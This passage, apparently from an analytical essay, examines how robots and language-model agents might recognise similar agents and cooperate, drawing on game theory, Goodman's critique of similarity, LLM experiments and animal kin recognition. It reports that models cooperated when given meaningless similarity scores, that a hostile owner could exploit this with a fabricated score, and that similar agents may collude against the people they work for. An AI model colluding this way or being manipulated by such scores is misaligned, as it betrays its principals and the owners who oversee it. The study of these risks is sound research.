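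By this definition, B itself may not be an agent. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it won't adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Most trained programs are like the thermostat, since their policy is fixed once training stops. If B's software is fixed, the agent is B plus the company that retrains it, and A can't give up its charger to that combination. A robot that changes its plans when someone tells it that a socket is dead would presumably count as an agent on its own.

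*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects in an appendix that the algorithm's answer depends on how the modeller draws the model. The algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only if the model includes mechanism variables, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. The appendix also criticises the algorithm for assuming that some variables represent utilities, and for returning a yes or no when a degree would be more fitting. A degree would also suit the owner, because a bonus can vary with it.

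### Using oneself as the template

*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) instead has the program use itself as its model of an agent. The program treats something in its surroundings as an agent if a variation on its own way of perceiving and choosing would predict what happens next.

The program starts with copies of its own trained networks. One turns an observation into an estimated state of the world, one predicts what each action would lead to, and one scores how valuable each state or action is. From these it predicts the next state as if an agent were choosing:

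p*(next state) = Σ P(aᵢ) · q(next state | present state, aᵢ).

The program uses the values it attributes to a supposed agent to compute P(aᵢ), the probability that the agent takes action aᵢ. Training reduces the gap between this prediction and what the program then observes. One penalty keeps the copied networks close to the originals, and another favors predictions that concentrate on one action over those that spread probability across all of them.

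In the test, the program had learned to collect food on a 15 × 15 grid. It then watched a trained agent head for the lower-left edge while a decoy wandered at random on the same grid. Over five runs, the program learned to imitate the trained agent, and after 35 episodes it scored far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the trained agent. Kuhn and colleagues infer that the program must have distinguished the agent from the decoy. This inference is fair but indirect, because the program never outputs which one is the agent. The comparison with a random walk also doesn't show how much the program's own networks contributed to its score.

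The program had the whole grid as input, and the researchers chose a starting agent with the same structure as its target. Nobody has yet tested what happens when the two differ more, or when several real agents are present. Still, the design provides something a drive needs, an internal signal that a reward function can use. That signal is the prediction error, which A could compute without access to B's internals.

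If A recognises agents by how well its own workings predict them, it also merges two of the owner's terms, "agent" and "similar agent". A may then fail to recognise something as an agent because it pursues goals in a very different way. An owner who wanted A to avoid collisions with every agent, but give way only to similar ones, would need a second detector.

### Everything resembles everything

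Even if A has found the agents correctly, it still has to decide which ones are like it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, available in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), that it can't do this by counting the properties they share.

In each stricture, Goodman denies that similarity explains something philosophers have used it to explain. Similarity doesn't make one thing a picture of another, since one dime isn't a picture of the next. It doesn't sort marks into letters, because a handwritten "a" may look more like a "d" than like a capital "A". It also doesn't settle when two actions are the same. Someone who has just swatted a fly and is told to do it again may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or to repeat the dance step. The owner's wheel counters had the same problem. Fourth and fifth, similarity explains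 neither metaphor nor prediction. Goodman remarks that the future will certainly resemble the past, but that nobody can tell from that alone in what way.

The sixth stricture concerns groups. Goodman imagines three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Similarly, one robot may share a make with a second, the second may share software with a third, and the third may share an owner with the first. A rule that rewards cooperation over any shared trait would lead all three to give way to one another, even though no trait is common to all of them.

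The seventh stricture is that similarity can't be measured by counting shared properties. If a world contains only A, B and a wheelie bin, and every possible grouping of them counts as a property, there are seven properties: three groupings with one member, three with two and one with all three.

| Pair | Groupings that contain both |
|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B} and {A, B, bin} |
| A and the bin | {A, bin} and {A, B, bin} |
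| B and the bin | {B, bin} and {A, B, bin} |

Every pair shares exactly two properties, so A is no more similar to B than to the bin. Adding more things doesn't make some pairs more similar than others. With n things in the world, a grouping that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

The grouping {A, bin} could correspond to a real property, since A and the bin could both be green, or both have stood on the north side of the street this morning. Satosi Watanabe reached the same result using descriptions instead of groupings. His theorem of the ugly duckling implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The version in Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* allows any description that combines simpler ones using "and", "or" and "not".

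Suppose A has two detectors, one for wheels and one for radio greetings. B sets off both, the bin has wheels but sends no greeting, and a tree sets off neither. B therefore shares one detector result with the bin and none with the tree. The two detectors allow four combinations of results, and a description can include or exclude each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 descriptions, such as "has wheels or sends no greeting". Exactly four of them fit both B and the bin, and exactly four fit both B and the tree. If A measures similarity by counting every shared description, the bin and the tree are equally similar to B, even though the bin shares more detector results with it.

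### Someone has to choose the weights

Blumson calls the conclusion "barely believable" and looks for a premise to reject. Admitting fewer properties doesn't automatically help. If we drop only the descriptions that fit nothing, every pair of things is still equally alike. If we keep only the most specific descriptions, any two things that differ share no properties, so their similarity is zero. Blumson proposes to keep counting properties but weight them by how natural or important they are.

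Goodman had considered weighting properties by importance but didn't trust the method, because importance changes with the context and with who is comparing. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and each passenger about where they are going. Similarity can still be useful, but a similarity score needs a purpose. In the case of a robot at a charger, the robot or its owner has one.

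The psychologist Amos Tversky's contrast model, from 1977, shows what the owner would have to fill in. It scores the similarity of x to y as

s(x, y) = θ·f(shared features) − α·f(features of x only) − β·f(features of y only),

where f measures how much a set of features matters. The owner must choose the list of features, the measure f and the three weights. Tversky needed separate weights because people's judgments are often lopsided. In experiments, people typically judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea.

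Unequal values of α and β would be a serious fault in a cooperative drive. Suppose robot A has three features, and a larger robot C has the same three plus an arm, a lift and a speaker. If each feature counts as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, then A's score for C is 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, while C's score for A is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the bonus starts at a score of 2, A gives way to C every day, and C never gives way in return. Setting α equal to β removes the fault, but the owner would have to know to look for it.

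A learning program still depends on a choice of which features count, although that choice may be harder to see. A's camera network already weights features according to the task it was trained on. If that task was avoiding collisions, size and speed probably count for a lot, and B may come out as very similar to a pram. Past examples alone can't settle which features should count, as the owner's labels at the charger showed. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proves a general theorem that covers both the duckling and Goodman's puzzle about "grue". This made-up colour word applies to things examined before some date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "grue" as well as "green".

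Goodman also points out that once you specify the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. "Similar in running version 7" just means that both run version 7. So the owner should replace "similar" in the rule with the specific feature.

### Four features the owner could write down

The main candidates for measuring similarity are appearance, code, behaviour and internal representation (the patterns of activity inside a network). They would require A to observe quite different things.

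| A and B are alike in | What A must observe | Where A could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | B's shape, markings and serial number | A's own camera and radio |
| Code | B's program, settings and current instructions | A copy from B, or someone who can vouch for it |
| Behaviour | What B sensed and what it then did, in many situations | A's camera for the actions; B's logs, or guesswork, for the inputs |
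| Internal representation | Activity inside B's network, and a way to match it to A's | B's operator |

Appearance is the only kind of similarity that A can read from its own sensors today. If the owner cares about software, it gives the wrong answer for the fleet robot that a rival bought and reprogrammed. It works as long as the fleet's robots look alike and nobody else's look like them. That depends on what other robots are on the market, and anyone can change it by repainting a robot.

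If A has B's code, checking for an exact match is easy, but measuring how similar the two programs are is much harder. Programs that differ only in the line that sets the sign of the reward can have opposite goals, and programs that share no lines can always behave the same way. No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they will always give the same outputs. Game theorists have studied players that read each other's code before they move, but a delivery robot doesn't normally share its code with unfamiliar agents. Besides the code, A would need B's instructions, which can differ between copies of the same software.

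Behaviour is closer to what the owner wants, because the owner wants B to give way in return. Beck and Ramstead give two precise definitions of this sort of likeness. Two systems are strongly equivalent if what happens at their boundaries over time has the same statistics, whatever is inside them. They are weakly equivalent if only their long-run averages or their rates of collecting reward match. Weak equivalence would be a poor choice for the charger, since a robot that barges in and one that waits its turn could earn the same reward per hour. To check for strong equivalence, A needs to know B's inputs as well as its actions. If A only sees B drive past the charger, it can't tell whether B was giving way or had a full battery. Beck and Ramstead also note that the equivalence holds only for a particular environment, so two robots that match on quiet streets may behave differently in a crowd.

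Comparing activations could in principle show a likeness or difference between two robots before it appears in their behaviour. For example, it might show that B's network responds to a waiting robot as A's does, even if B has never met one at a charger. But the two networks may encode the same thing in different places, so someone has to work out which patterns in B correspond to which in A, and A can sense neither B's activations nor that correspondence. A can read its own activations, and it could compare how its network responds to B with how it responds to information about itself. Because both responses are inside A, this would show whether A represents B as being like itself, not whether B is like A, and the empty shell might do just as well as B.

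So A depends on someone else to supply the evidence for three of the four. The fleet's operator is the obvious party, since it may hold both robots' code, logs and activations. The operator could do the comparison on its own servers and send A a single number.

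## Does a similarity score lead programs to cooperate with the right partners?

Suppose the operator compares the two robots and tells A that B is 90% similar to it. If A has a built-in bonus for giving way to similar robots, it can use this score to decide when the bonus applies. But A may have no such bonus and want only to make its own deliveries. In the payoff table for the charger, A made more deliveries by staying plugged in whatever B did, and that argument doesn't depend on what B is like. Some philosophers and game theorists think that even this selfish A should sometimes give way because of the score.

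### Playing against a copy

Their clearest case is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which B is an exact copy of A and faces the same situation. B decides whatever A decides, so the robots will make either 3 extra deliveries each or 1 each, and neither can get 5. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the reasoning that leads to cooperation here "superrationality". Superrational players expect anyone who reasons as they do to reach the same answer, so they pick the answer that is best if everyone picks it.

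Philosophers disagree about whether this is sound. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes evidential decision theory as recommending the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and A's choice has no effect on B's.

Let s be the probability that B's choice matches A's. On the evidential view, A can expect 3s deliveries from giving way and s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s from staying, so it should give way if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. If s is 90%, A can expect 2.7 deliveries from giving way and 1.4 from staying. On the causal view, s is irrelevant because A can't influence the probability p that B gives way. A can then expect 3p deliveries from giving way and 1 + 4p from staying, so it should stay whatever p is.

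Causal theorists point to cases in which it looks foolish to choose an action because it would be evidence of something good. For example, a worn battery might make a robot both reluctant to unplug and likely to break down. Staying plugged in is then evidence that the battery is worn, but unplugging early won't repair it. An evidential theorist can answer that the battery was worn before A began to deliberate, whereas the copy's choice results from the same deliberation as A's. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view, and cite thought experiments by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which causal reasoners make choices that are inconsistent over time and evidential reasoners don't.

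For people this has mostly been a curiosity, since nobody meets an exact copy of themselves. Kundu and colleagues think it matters more for AI agents, which may use the same module to decide. But the effect of the operator's similarity score on what A does will depend on how A reasons, and the operator can't learn that by measuring similarity more carefully.

### Reading the other program

Game theorists found a way to get cooperation without settling the dispute over causal decision theory. Each owner submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it moves. The simplest cooperative program gives way if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise stays. If both owners submit it, both robots give way. Neither owner can do better by switching, because any change to the code means the programs no longer match, so the other robot stays. A causal theorist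 can accept this, since the owner's choice of program affects what the other program does.

Requiring an exact match is brittle, though. If one owner renames a variable or adds a comment, the robots stop cooperating even though they would still behave identically. Two firms that wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly not match.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a program that searches for a proof instead. It gives way if it can prove that the other program will give way to it. Two such programs give way to each other, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P itself. Let P be "both programs give way". If there were a proof of P, both programs would find it and give way, so P would be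 true. The system can prove this from the code of the two programs, so it can also prove P. Both programs then find the proof and give way.

Renaming variables no longer matters, because the proof depends on what the programs do. A program that always stays gets no cooperation, since no sound proof could show that it gives way. But the method only works on code that a prover can analyse, and it is hard to prove anything about a neural network with billions of weights.

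Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, list further obstacles. Agents can rarely read each other completely. When they can, many outcomes become stable, including some that are worse for the players than those they would have reached without reading each other. Learning is also awkward, since at least one network must take a network as large as itself as input.

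### One number instead of the code

Their alternative is for each program to see a single number that says how different the two programs are. In the simplest version, each owner submits only a threshold θ. The robot gives way if the number it sees is at most θ, and otherwise stays. The number is

d = |θ_A − θ_B| + Z,

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each robot.

Suppose both owners choose a threshold of 1, so both robots always give way. In the paper's example they get 3 each, while a robot that stays when the other gives way gets 4, and the remaining payoffs are 1 and 0 as before. Now A's owner, hoping to gain more, lowers A's threshold to 0.9. The thresholds now differ by 0.1, so both robots see a larger difference. A gives way only when Z is at most 0.8, which is 80% of the time, and B gives way only 90% of the time. A's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

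Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support any outcome in which each player does at least as well as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. These are the same outcomes that programs can support by reading each other's full code. In the proof, the number is 0 if both owners submitted the prescribed policies and 1 otherwise, and a 1 triggers punishment.

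Under the theorem, whoever defines the similarity score has a lot of influence over which outcomes are stable. These can be lopsided, such as one in which A always gives way and B does so only two thirds of the time. The researchers rule out such outcomes by requiring, among other things, that a program never looks less similar to its exact copy than to another program. For a class of symmetric games, the best stable outcome then gives both players the same payoff. Mutual defection is still stable, however, and a score that is always the same adds no new stable outcomes because it carries no information.

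Programs don't find the cooperative outcome easily either. When the researchers started two networks from random settings and let them take turns adapting to each other, the networks generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against randomly generated opponents, the networks settled on partial cooperation. The payoffs were enough to sustain that cooperation while each network learned to do the best for itself.

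All of this assumes that the similarity score is credible. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator might supply it, or that the agents might see that they came from the same code base. A has neither source unless the operator is honest and has measured the right thing.

### What language models do with the number

Kundu and colleagues told each of their nine language models, most of them small or inexpensive, that the other agent was X% similar in how it reasons about the choice. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They collected ten replies per setting, so the rates are rough.

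Of the eight models that had defected without a score, six (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) never cooperated at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Each reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose more or less at random at every score.

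Claude Haiku's written reasoning suggests an explanation for its surprising fall in cooperation. In one reply at 100% similarity, it argued that both players reason identically and that defecting is better whatever the other does, so both will defect. Hofstadter uses the same premise of identical reasoning to argue for cooperation. At 80%, Haiku treated the score as a probability in some replies and calculated that cooperating had the higher expected payoff.

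The models' responses also depended on the wording. When the researchers gave every score as a difference, such as "20% different" instead of "80% similar", Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini's responses hardly changed. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

The researchers then tried five of the models on four more games. In Chicken, where two cars drive at each other and the cooperative choice is to swerve, most scores made the models swerve more often. But at a score of 0%, Gemma never swerved, and Gemini swerved only 70% of the time. One rationale was that a completely different player would not also drive straight. An operator may therefore make a robot more aggressive by reporting a low score than by reporting nothing.

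### How similar is similar enough?

The models often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. The score doesn't specify what the other player does otherwise. Most replies assumed it would defect, while a few assumed it would do the opposite of what the model did. With the paper's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating has the higher expected payoff above a score of 50% on the first assumption and above 75% on the second. A score of 60% therefore favors cooperating on the first assumption and defecting on the second.

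Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium* for two players who follow the same strategy. If one player switches to another strategy, the other makes the same switch with probability s and otherwise stays put. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no such switch raises the first player's expected payoff. If s is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's strategy as fixed. If s is 1, the players choose whichever shared strategy is best for both.

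Suppose both robots give way and A considers staying instead. With probability s, B also stays and A gets 1. Otherwise, B still gives way and A gets 5. A's expected payoff from staying is s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s. When s is at least 1/2, this is no better than the 3 A gets if both give way.

But A could also stay only some of the time, say with probability e. B then stays with probability se, and A expects

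3(1 − e)(1 − se) + 5e(1 − se) + e · se = 3 + e(2 − 3s) − se².

When e is very small, the last term hardly matters, so A gains whenever 2 − 3s is positive. Giving way is therefore stable against every switch only if s is at least 2/3. Occasional cheating is harder to deter because staying gains A 2 deliveries when B gives way but only 1 when B stays too, and a robot that rarely cheats almost always gets the larger gain when it does.

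| What A assumes | Score needed with 3, 2, 1, 0 | Score needed with 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| If B doesn't match A, B stays | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| If B doesn't match A, B does the opposite | 3/4 | 5/7 |
| Similarity equilibrium, A either gives way or stays | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Similarity equilibrium, A may also mix the two | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Cooperation declines gradually as the score falls below 2/3. Both robots staying is stable only at scores up to 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the same method gives an equilibrium in which each robot gives way with probability (4s − 1)/(1 + s), which is two thirds of the time at a score of 1/2. The gain from cheating is also tiny just below 2/3. At a score of 0.6, A's best way to cheat is to stay one time in six, which gains it less than 0.02 of a delivery and may be too little for a real robot to detect.

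The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the threshold robots. When A's owner made A stay 20% of the time, B stayed only 10% of the time. That was enough to deter the change with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A would average 3.08 deliveries and its owner would leave the change in place.

The definition describes the behavior of language models fairly well. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperating so that the threshold fell from 50% to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma moved to near-full cooperation at scores of 10% to 30%. The definition is less accurate with more players. In a game where three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally, the predicted threshold is again 50%, yet DeepSeek and Gemma paid in at most 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never did. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a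 score of 50% there is only a 25% chance that both of the other players do the same. The models may well have reasoned this way, but it doesn't justify their caution, since each contribution adds the same amount to every player's share whether or not the others contribute.

### Scores that measure nothing

A threshold is useful only if the score is informative about the partner. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score came from. Seven sources were published sets of test questions, on subjects including expert knowledge, moral dilemmas and personal interests. One was the models' own behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other two were controls, in which an outside process rolled dice or tossed coins for each model and the score measured how similar the two sequences were.

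The source made very little difference, although the prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant it was. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated even when the score compared dice rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the noise came out at 100%. In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, a number that carries no information gives the players no new reason to cooperate. (People aren't immune to this either. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday.)

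In the control conditions, the partner stayed the same, but the word "similar" and a percentage changed the decision. This is close to the first trial suggested by McDermott's renaming test, in which only the robot's description changes. The owner of a hostile robot could get programs to cooperate with it just by having a 95% score attached to it.

The researchers also computed real scores for five of the models on four sets of questions. For most of them, the score was the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. Alternatively, they showed one model another's answers, explanations or both, and asked it to rate how similar the two models were. They didn't show the judging model its own answers or tell it that the score would be used later.

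The models gave each other high similarity ratings, between 62% and 99%, but they agreed far less than those ratings suggested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model was being judged, which is a serious defect in a detector of similar agents. Ratings fell when the judge saw only the other model's answers, so explanations seem to make models look more alike.

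When the models played using these scores, mutual cooperation was worth 2 points to each player and mutual defection 1. The models almost always defected when the score was answer agreement on the expert exam, averaging 1.02 points. They averaged 1.62 when it was their own ratings on the same exam. The highest average, 1.80, came from ratings based on explanations of answers to a personality test. This matched the result for enforceable contracts, the best of the other ways of encouraging cooperation in the comparison.

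But a high average doesn't show that the models chose their partners well. One of the five, GPT-5.4 mini, had defected at every score. The average would also have been 1.80 if GPT had defected against everyone and the other four had cooperated with everyone, including GPT. In each game between GPT and one of the four, GPT would have scored 3 and its partner 0. The four should be able to use a similarity score to recognize GPT as a likely defector as well as to find each other, but there is little reason to expect this of a score based on answers to moral or personality questions.

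More capable models may do better, and Kundu and colleagues expect that future models could examine the basis of a score more critically. But greater capability could also make models respond more strongly to scores they believe. The paper cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory.

### Working out similarity from behaviour

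An agent could avoid relying on a supplied score by watching what its partner does. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues describe an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which estimates whether another agent has the same utility function as itself. For two players, its own utility function is

U_A = R_A + q · R_B,

where R_A and R_B are the two players' payoffs and q is A's current belief that B has the same utility function. If A is sure that B is like it, it values B's payoff as much as its own. If A is sure that B isn't, it ignores B's payoff.

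Suppose A can give up 1 unit to give B 3. A does so if 3q is greater than 1, where q is the probability it assigns to B being a reciprocator, so q must be above one third. A starts with q at 50% and divides the rest equally between two other types, a selfish agent and an altruist that always values everyone equally. Suppose also that each agent makes a mistake about 10% of the time. If B refuses to give without provocation, the paper's updating rule lowers q to about 10%, and A stops giving. If A had refused first, a reciprocator would have had good reason to refuse in return, so the same refusal raises q to about 65%.

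The Reciprocator therefore has to track what B believes about A as well as what B does. In simulated evolution, where successful types leave more copies, it outcompeted simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. It quickly identified selfish partners but found it harder to tell fellow Reciprocators from altruists. It judges similarity only by the part of the utility function that concerns other agents' welfare, so a robot with hospital parcels and one with school parcels could still count as similar. That feature is sensible for the charger, but a robot would need some way to read the payoffs, which the simulation supplies.

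Meulemans and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a different kind of agent, which uses a single model to predict both its own future actions and the rest of the world. It has to learn about itself from evidence, as it does about others. If its actions and B's have tended to be correlated, it treats its own choice as evidence about B's. It doesn't add anyone else's payoff to its own.

Suppose robot A considers it equally likely that robot B always chooses as A does or that B decides by tossing a coin. A hasn't yet worked out what it will do and considers both options equally likely. If A gives way, the probability that B does too is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so A expects 2.25 deliveries. If A stays, the probability that B gives way is 0.25, and A expects 2. A therefore gives way. If they make different choices even once, A can rule out that B always chooses as A does. From then on, A expects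 3 deliveries from staying and 1.5 from giving way, so it stays.

The paper defines an *embedded equilibrium* as behaviour in which each agent does what is best given how similar the agents really are. In the subjective version, each agent does what is best given how similar it believes they are. The proof that these agents settle down covers the subjective version, and it requires that each agent's hypotheses include the true one. An agent may therefore settle into cooperation or defection because of a mistaken belief about its partner. The most general version of the agent also favours similarity from the start, because it gives simpler worlds a higher initial probability, and a world in which two agents run related programs takes less information to describe than one in which they don't.

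Some evidence suggests that language models reason along these lines. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on such models consistently reach stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan for the best outcome. Kundu and colleagues explain that these agents could see their whole history with a partner, or how both had played against the same third parties. This gave them evidence they could check, unlike a bare percentage.

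Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated the effect of similarity from that of identity in seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices would match their own as with a copy of themselves whose choices would match. Their apparent loyalty to copies was therefore a response to the expected match.

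Similar internal representations also seem to predict cooperation. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied 276 pairs of language models in eight games and found that pairs with more similar representations cooperated more, but showed less novelty and creativity. This supports a similarity score better than the models' ratings of each other do, because the researchers measured both the similarity and the cooperation. But the result is an average over pairs, so it may not hold for the one partner a robot meets at the charger.

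### What is left for a drive to do

Most of these agents have no drive to cooperate. The threshold robots' owners and the embedded agents wanted only their own payoffs. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated because they had concluded that it would earn them more points. Another model checked their reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important in every setting, and concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of replies.

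The Bayesian Reciprocator is the exception. It has a drive in the full sense because its code adds the partner's payoff, weighted by an internal signal, to its own utility. It also shows that a designer can write such a drive without a fixed definition of similarity in appearance or code, if the program has a list of the types of agent it might meet.

The drive A needs therefore depends on how A already reasons. If it reasons causally, it needs a bonus of at least 2 for giving way, however similar it is to B. If it reasons evidentially and trusts a score of s, a bonus of 2 − 3s is enough, by the formula for occasional cheating. At a score of 1/3 it needs a bonus of 1, and from 2/3 upwards it needs none, so a drive to cooperate with similar agents is redundant for this robot when the agents are most similar. The drive would matter most for programs that learn by ordinary trial and error, like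 the networks that started from random settings and learned to defect.

Adding a drive doesn't make the score more reliable. If A's bonus depends on the same score, a score based on dice rolls will mislead a robot with a drive as easily as it misled Gemini. And where a score does lead similar agents to cooperate, they may cooperate against the people they work for, as Kundu and colleagues warn.

The owner also can't tell from ordinary meetings whether A has acquired a drive or only a strategy, because either would make it give way to a robot with a high score. The owner could find out by letting B go first. Once A has watched B reverse away from the charger, A's own choice is no longer evidence about B's. If the two will never meet again, a purely strategic A will stay and take its 5 deliveries, but an A with a large enough bonus will still give way.

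## How do animals recognise their own kind, and how are they deceived?

Many animals already have something like the drive the robots' owner wants. They give up food, safety or chances to breed for relatives, without an operator sending them a similarity score. Natural selection depends on a world state, the number of copies of an animal's genes that survive in its own offspring and in other bodies. But a nervous system receives only light, sound, smell, touch and signals from the body, so genes can only tie helping to something the animal senses. We can therefore compare evolution to a designer who could write only sensory rules, but had millions of years for the bad ones to die out.

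### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a costly act of help. The behaviour spreads if

rb > c,

where c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains, both counted in offspring. The symbol r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Suppose a bird loses one chick of its own by helping a sibling raise three more. Then rb is 1.5, which is more than 1, so the tendency to help spreads. If the bird does the same for a cousin, rb is only 0.375 and the tendency dies out.

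Biologists have rarely measured all three terms in the wild. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, did so for a small woodland bird in a valley near Sheffield. Predators destroy most of the nests there, and some birds that lose their broods late in the season go and feed another pair's chicks. Each helper raises a male chick's chance of surviving to breed locally by about 6.2 percentage points. (The researchers counted males because most young females leave the valley.) With 8.9 chicks in a brood, 53% of them male, one helper adds

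8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062 ≈ 0.292 male recruits.

The average helper's relatedness to the brood is 0.16, which makes this benefit worth 0.0467. The chicks' father also survives a little better when he has help, which brings the total to 0.0479. But helping lowers the helper's chance of surviving to the next season by 0.23. A pair produces 0.26 male recruits in an average year, and a father's relatedness to the chicks in his nest is 0.48, so the cost is 0.23 × 0.26 × 0.48 = 0.0287. The benefit exceeds the cost by about 67%.

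The cost is the least certain of these numbers. Birds that helped survived better than birds that could have helped a relative and didn't, and Hatchwell and colleagues had to infer the cost by assuming that the second group was in poor condition. The benefit is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.53 recruits, and the inequality fails at the bottom of that range. The study is good evidence for the rule in this species, but not a precise confirmation.

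Hamilton's rule doesn't require a bird to know r. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, showed this with simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food items towards a white wall, and each robot's neural network determined whether it kept the reward for an item or shared it among the other seven. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the 33 connections in its network. The researchers tried 25 combinations of relatedness and cost, and ran each for 500 generations in 20 separate populations. At the start, the robots shared about half of the items. Sharing became the norm whenever r was greater than c/b and fell almost to zero whenever r was smaller.

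The robots' sensors could distinguish a robot from a food item, but not a relative from a stranger, and the network had no memory of past meetings. Robots in groups of clones evolved to share with any robot nearby. A drive can therefore benefit similar agents without detecting similarity, if the surroundings guarantee that the agents nearby are similar. A fleet alone in a locked depot would meet this condition, but robots A and B don't, because they are on a public street.

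### Cues that stand in for kinship

Most animals meet both relatives and strangers, and they respond to cues that usually go with kinship. The simplest cue is location. In one South American poison frog, females lay their eggs on the ground inside a male's territory, and an adult later carries the tadpoles to water on its back. *Adopt, ignore, or kill?* found that males treat a clutch differently depending on whether they hold the territory, which is a proxy for having fathered the clutch. Females rely on the clutch's exact location and not on anything about the eggs, according to *Sex-specific offspring discrimination reflects respective risks and costs of misdirected care*. In *Induced parental care in a poison frog*, placing unrelated tadpoles on adults' backs was enough to make the adults carry them to water. The frogs seem to respond to the touch of the tadpoles, since egg jelly didn't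 have the same effect.

An animal may rely on location even when it could sense a more reliable cue. Little auks are seabirds that nest in dense colonies, and their chicks have individually distinct calls. Yet Kidawa, Wojczulanis-Jakubas and colleagues (2023) found in *Mine or my neighbours' offspring* that parents accept a neighbour's chick swapped into their nest.

Familiarity is a second cue. Damaraland mole-rats, which live underground in southern Africa, use it to avoid mating with relatives, which poses the same recognition problem as choosing whom to help. *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats* reports an experiment that paired females with males that were either familiar or unfamiliar, and either related or unrelated. None of the females with familiar males produced a litter. All of the females with unfamiliar males produced at least one, and kinship made no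 difference to the number of litters or pups. Like the two trials based on McDermott's renaming test, the experiment varied the cue (familiarity) and the target (kinship) separately, and the mole-rats responded to the cue.

Some species identify relatives they have never met, such as siblings from another breeding season, by comparing a stranger's smell or appearance with a template learned from themselves or their family. Biologists call this phenotype matching. In *Odor-Based Recognition of Familiar and Related Conspecifics*, captive Humboldt penguins chose between kennels that carried the scents of other penguins. They entered kennels that smelled of unfamiliar non-relatives sooner than those that smelled of unfamiliar relatives, and stayed in them longer. Familiarity can't explain this difference, because the birds had met neither group. Not every comparison reached statistical significance.

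An animal can use itself as a template more easily for smells than for looks. *Mandrill mothers associate with infants who look like their own offspring* points out that animals in the wild probably see little of their own faces, so a visual template has to come from relatives. Robot A has the same problem because its camera points outwards.

Leedale, Li and Hatchwell (2020) conclude in *Kith or Kin?* that genetic cues to kinship are rare, and that learned or environmental cues better explain how most social birds recognise kin.

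### Goslings, boots and boxes

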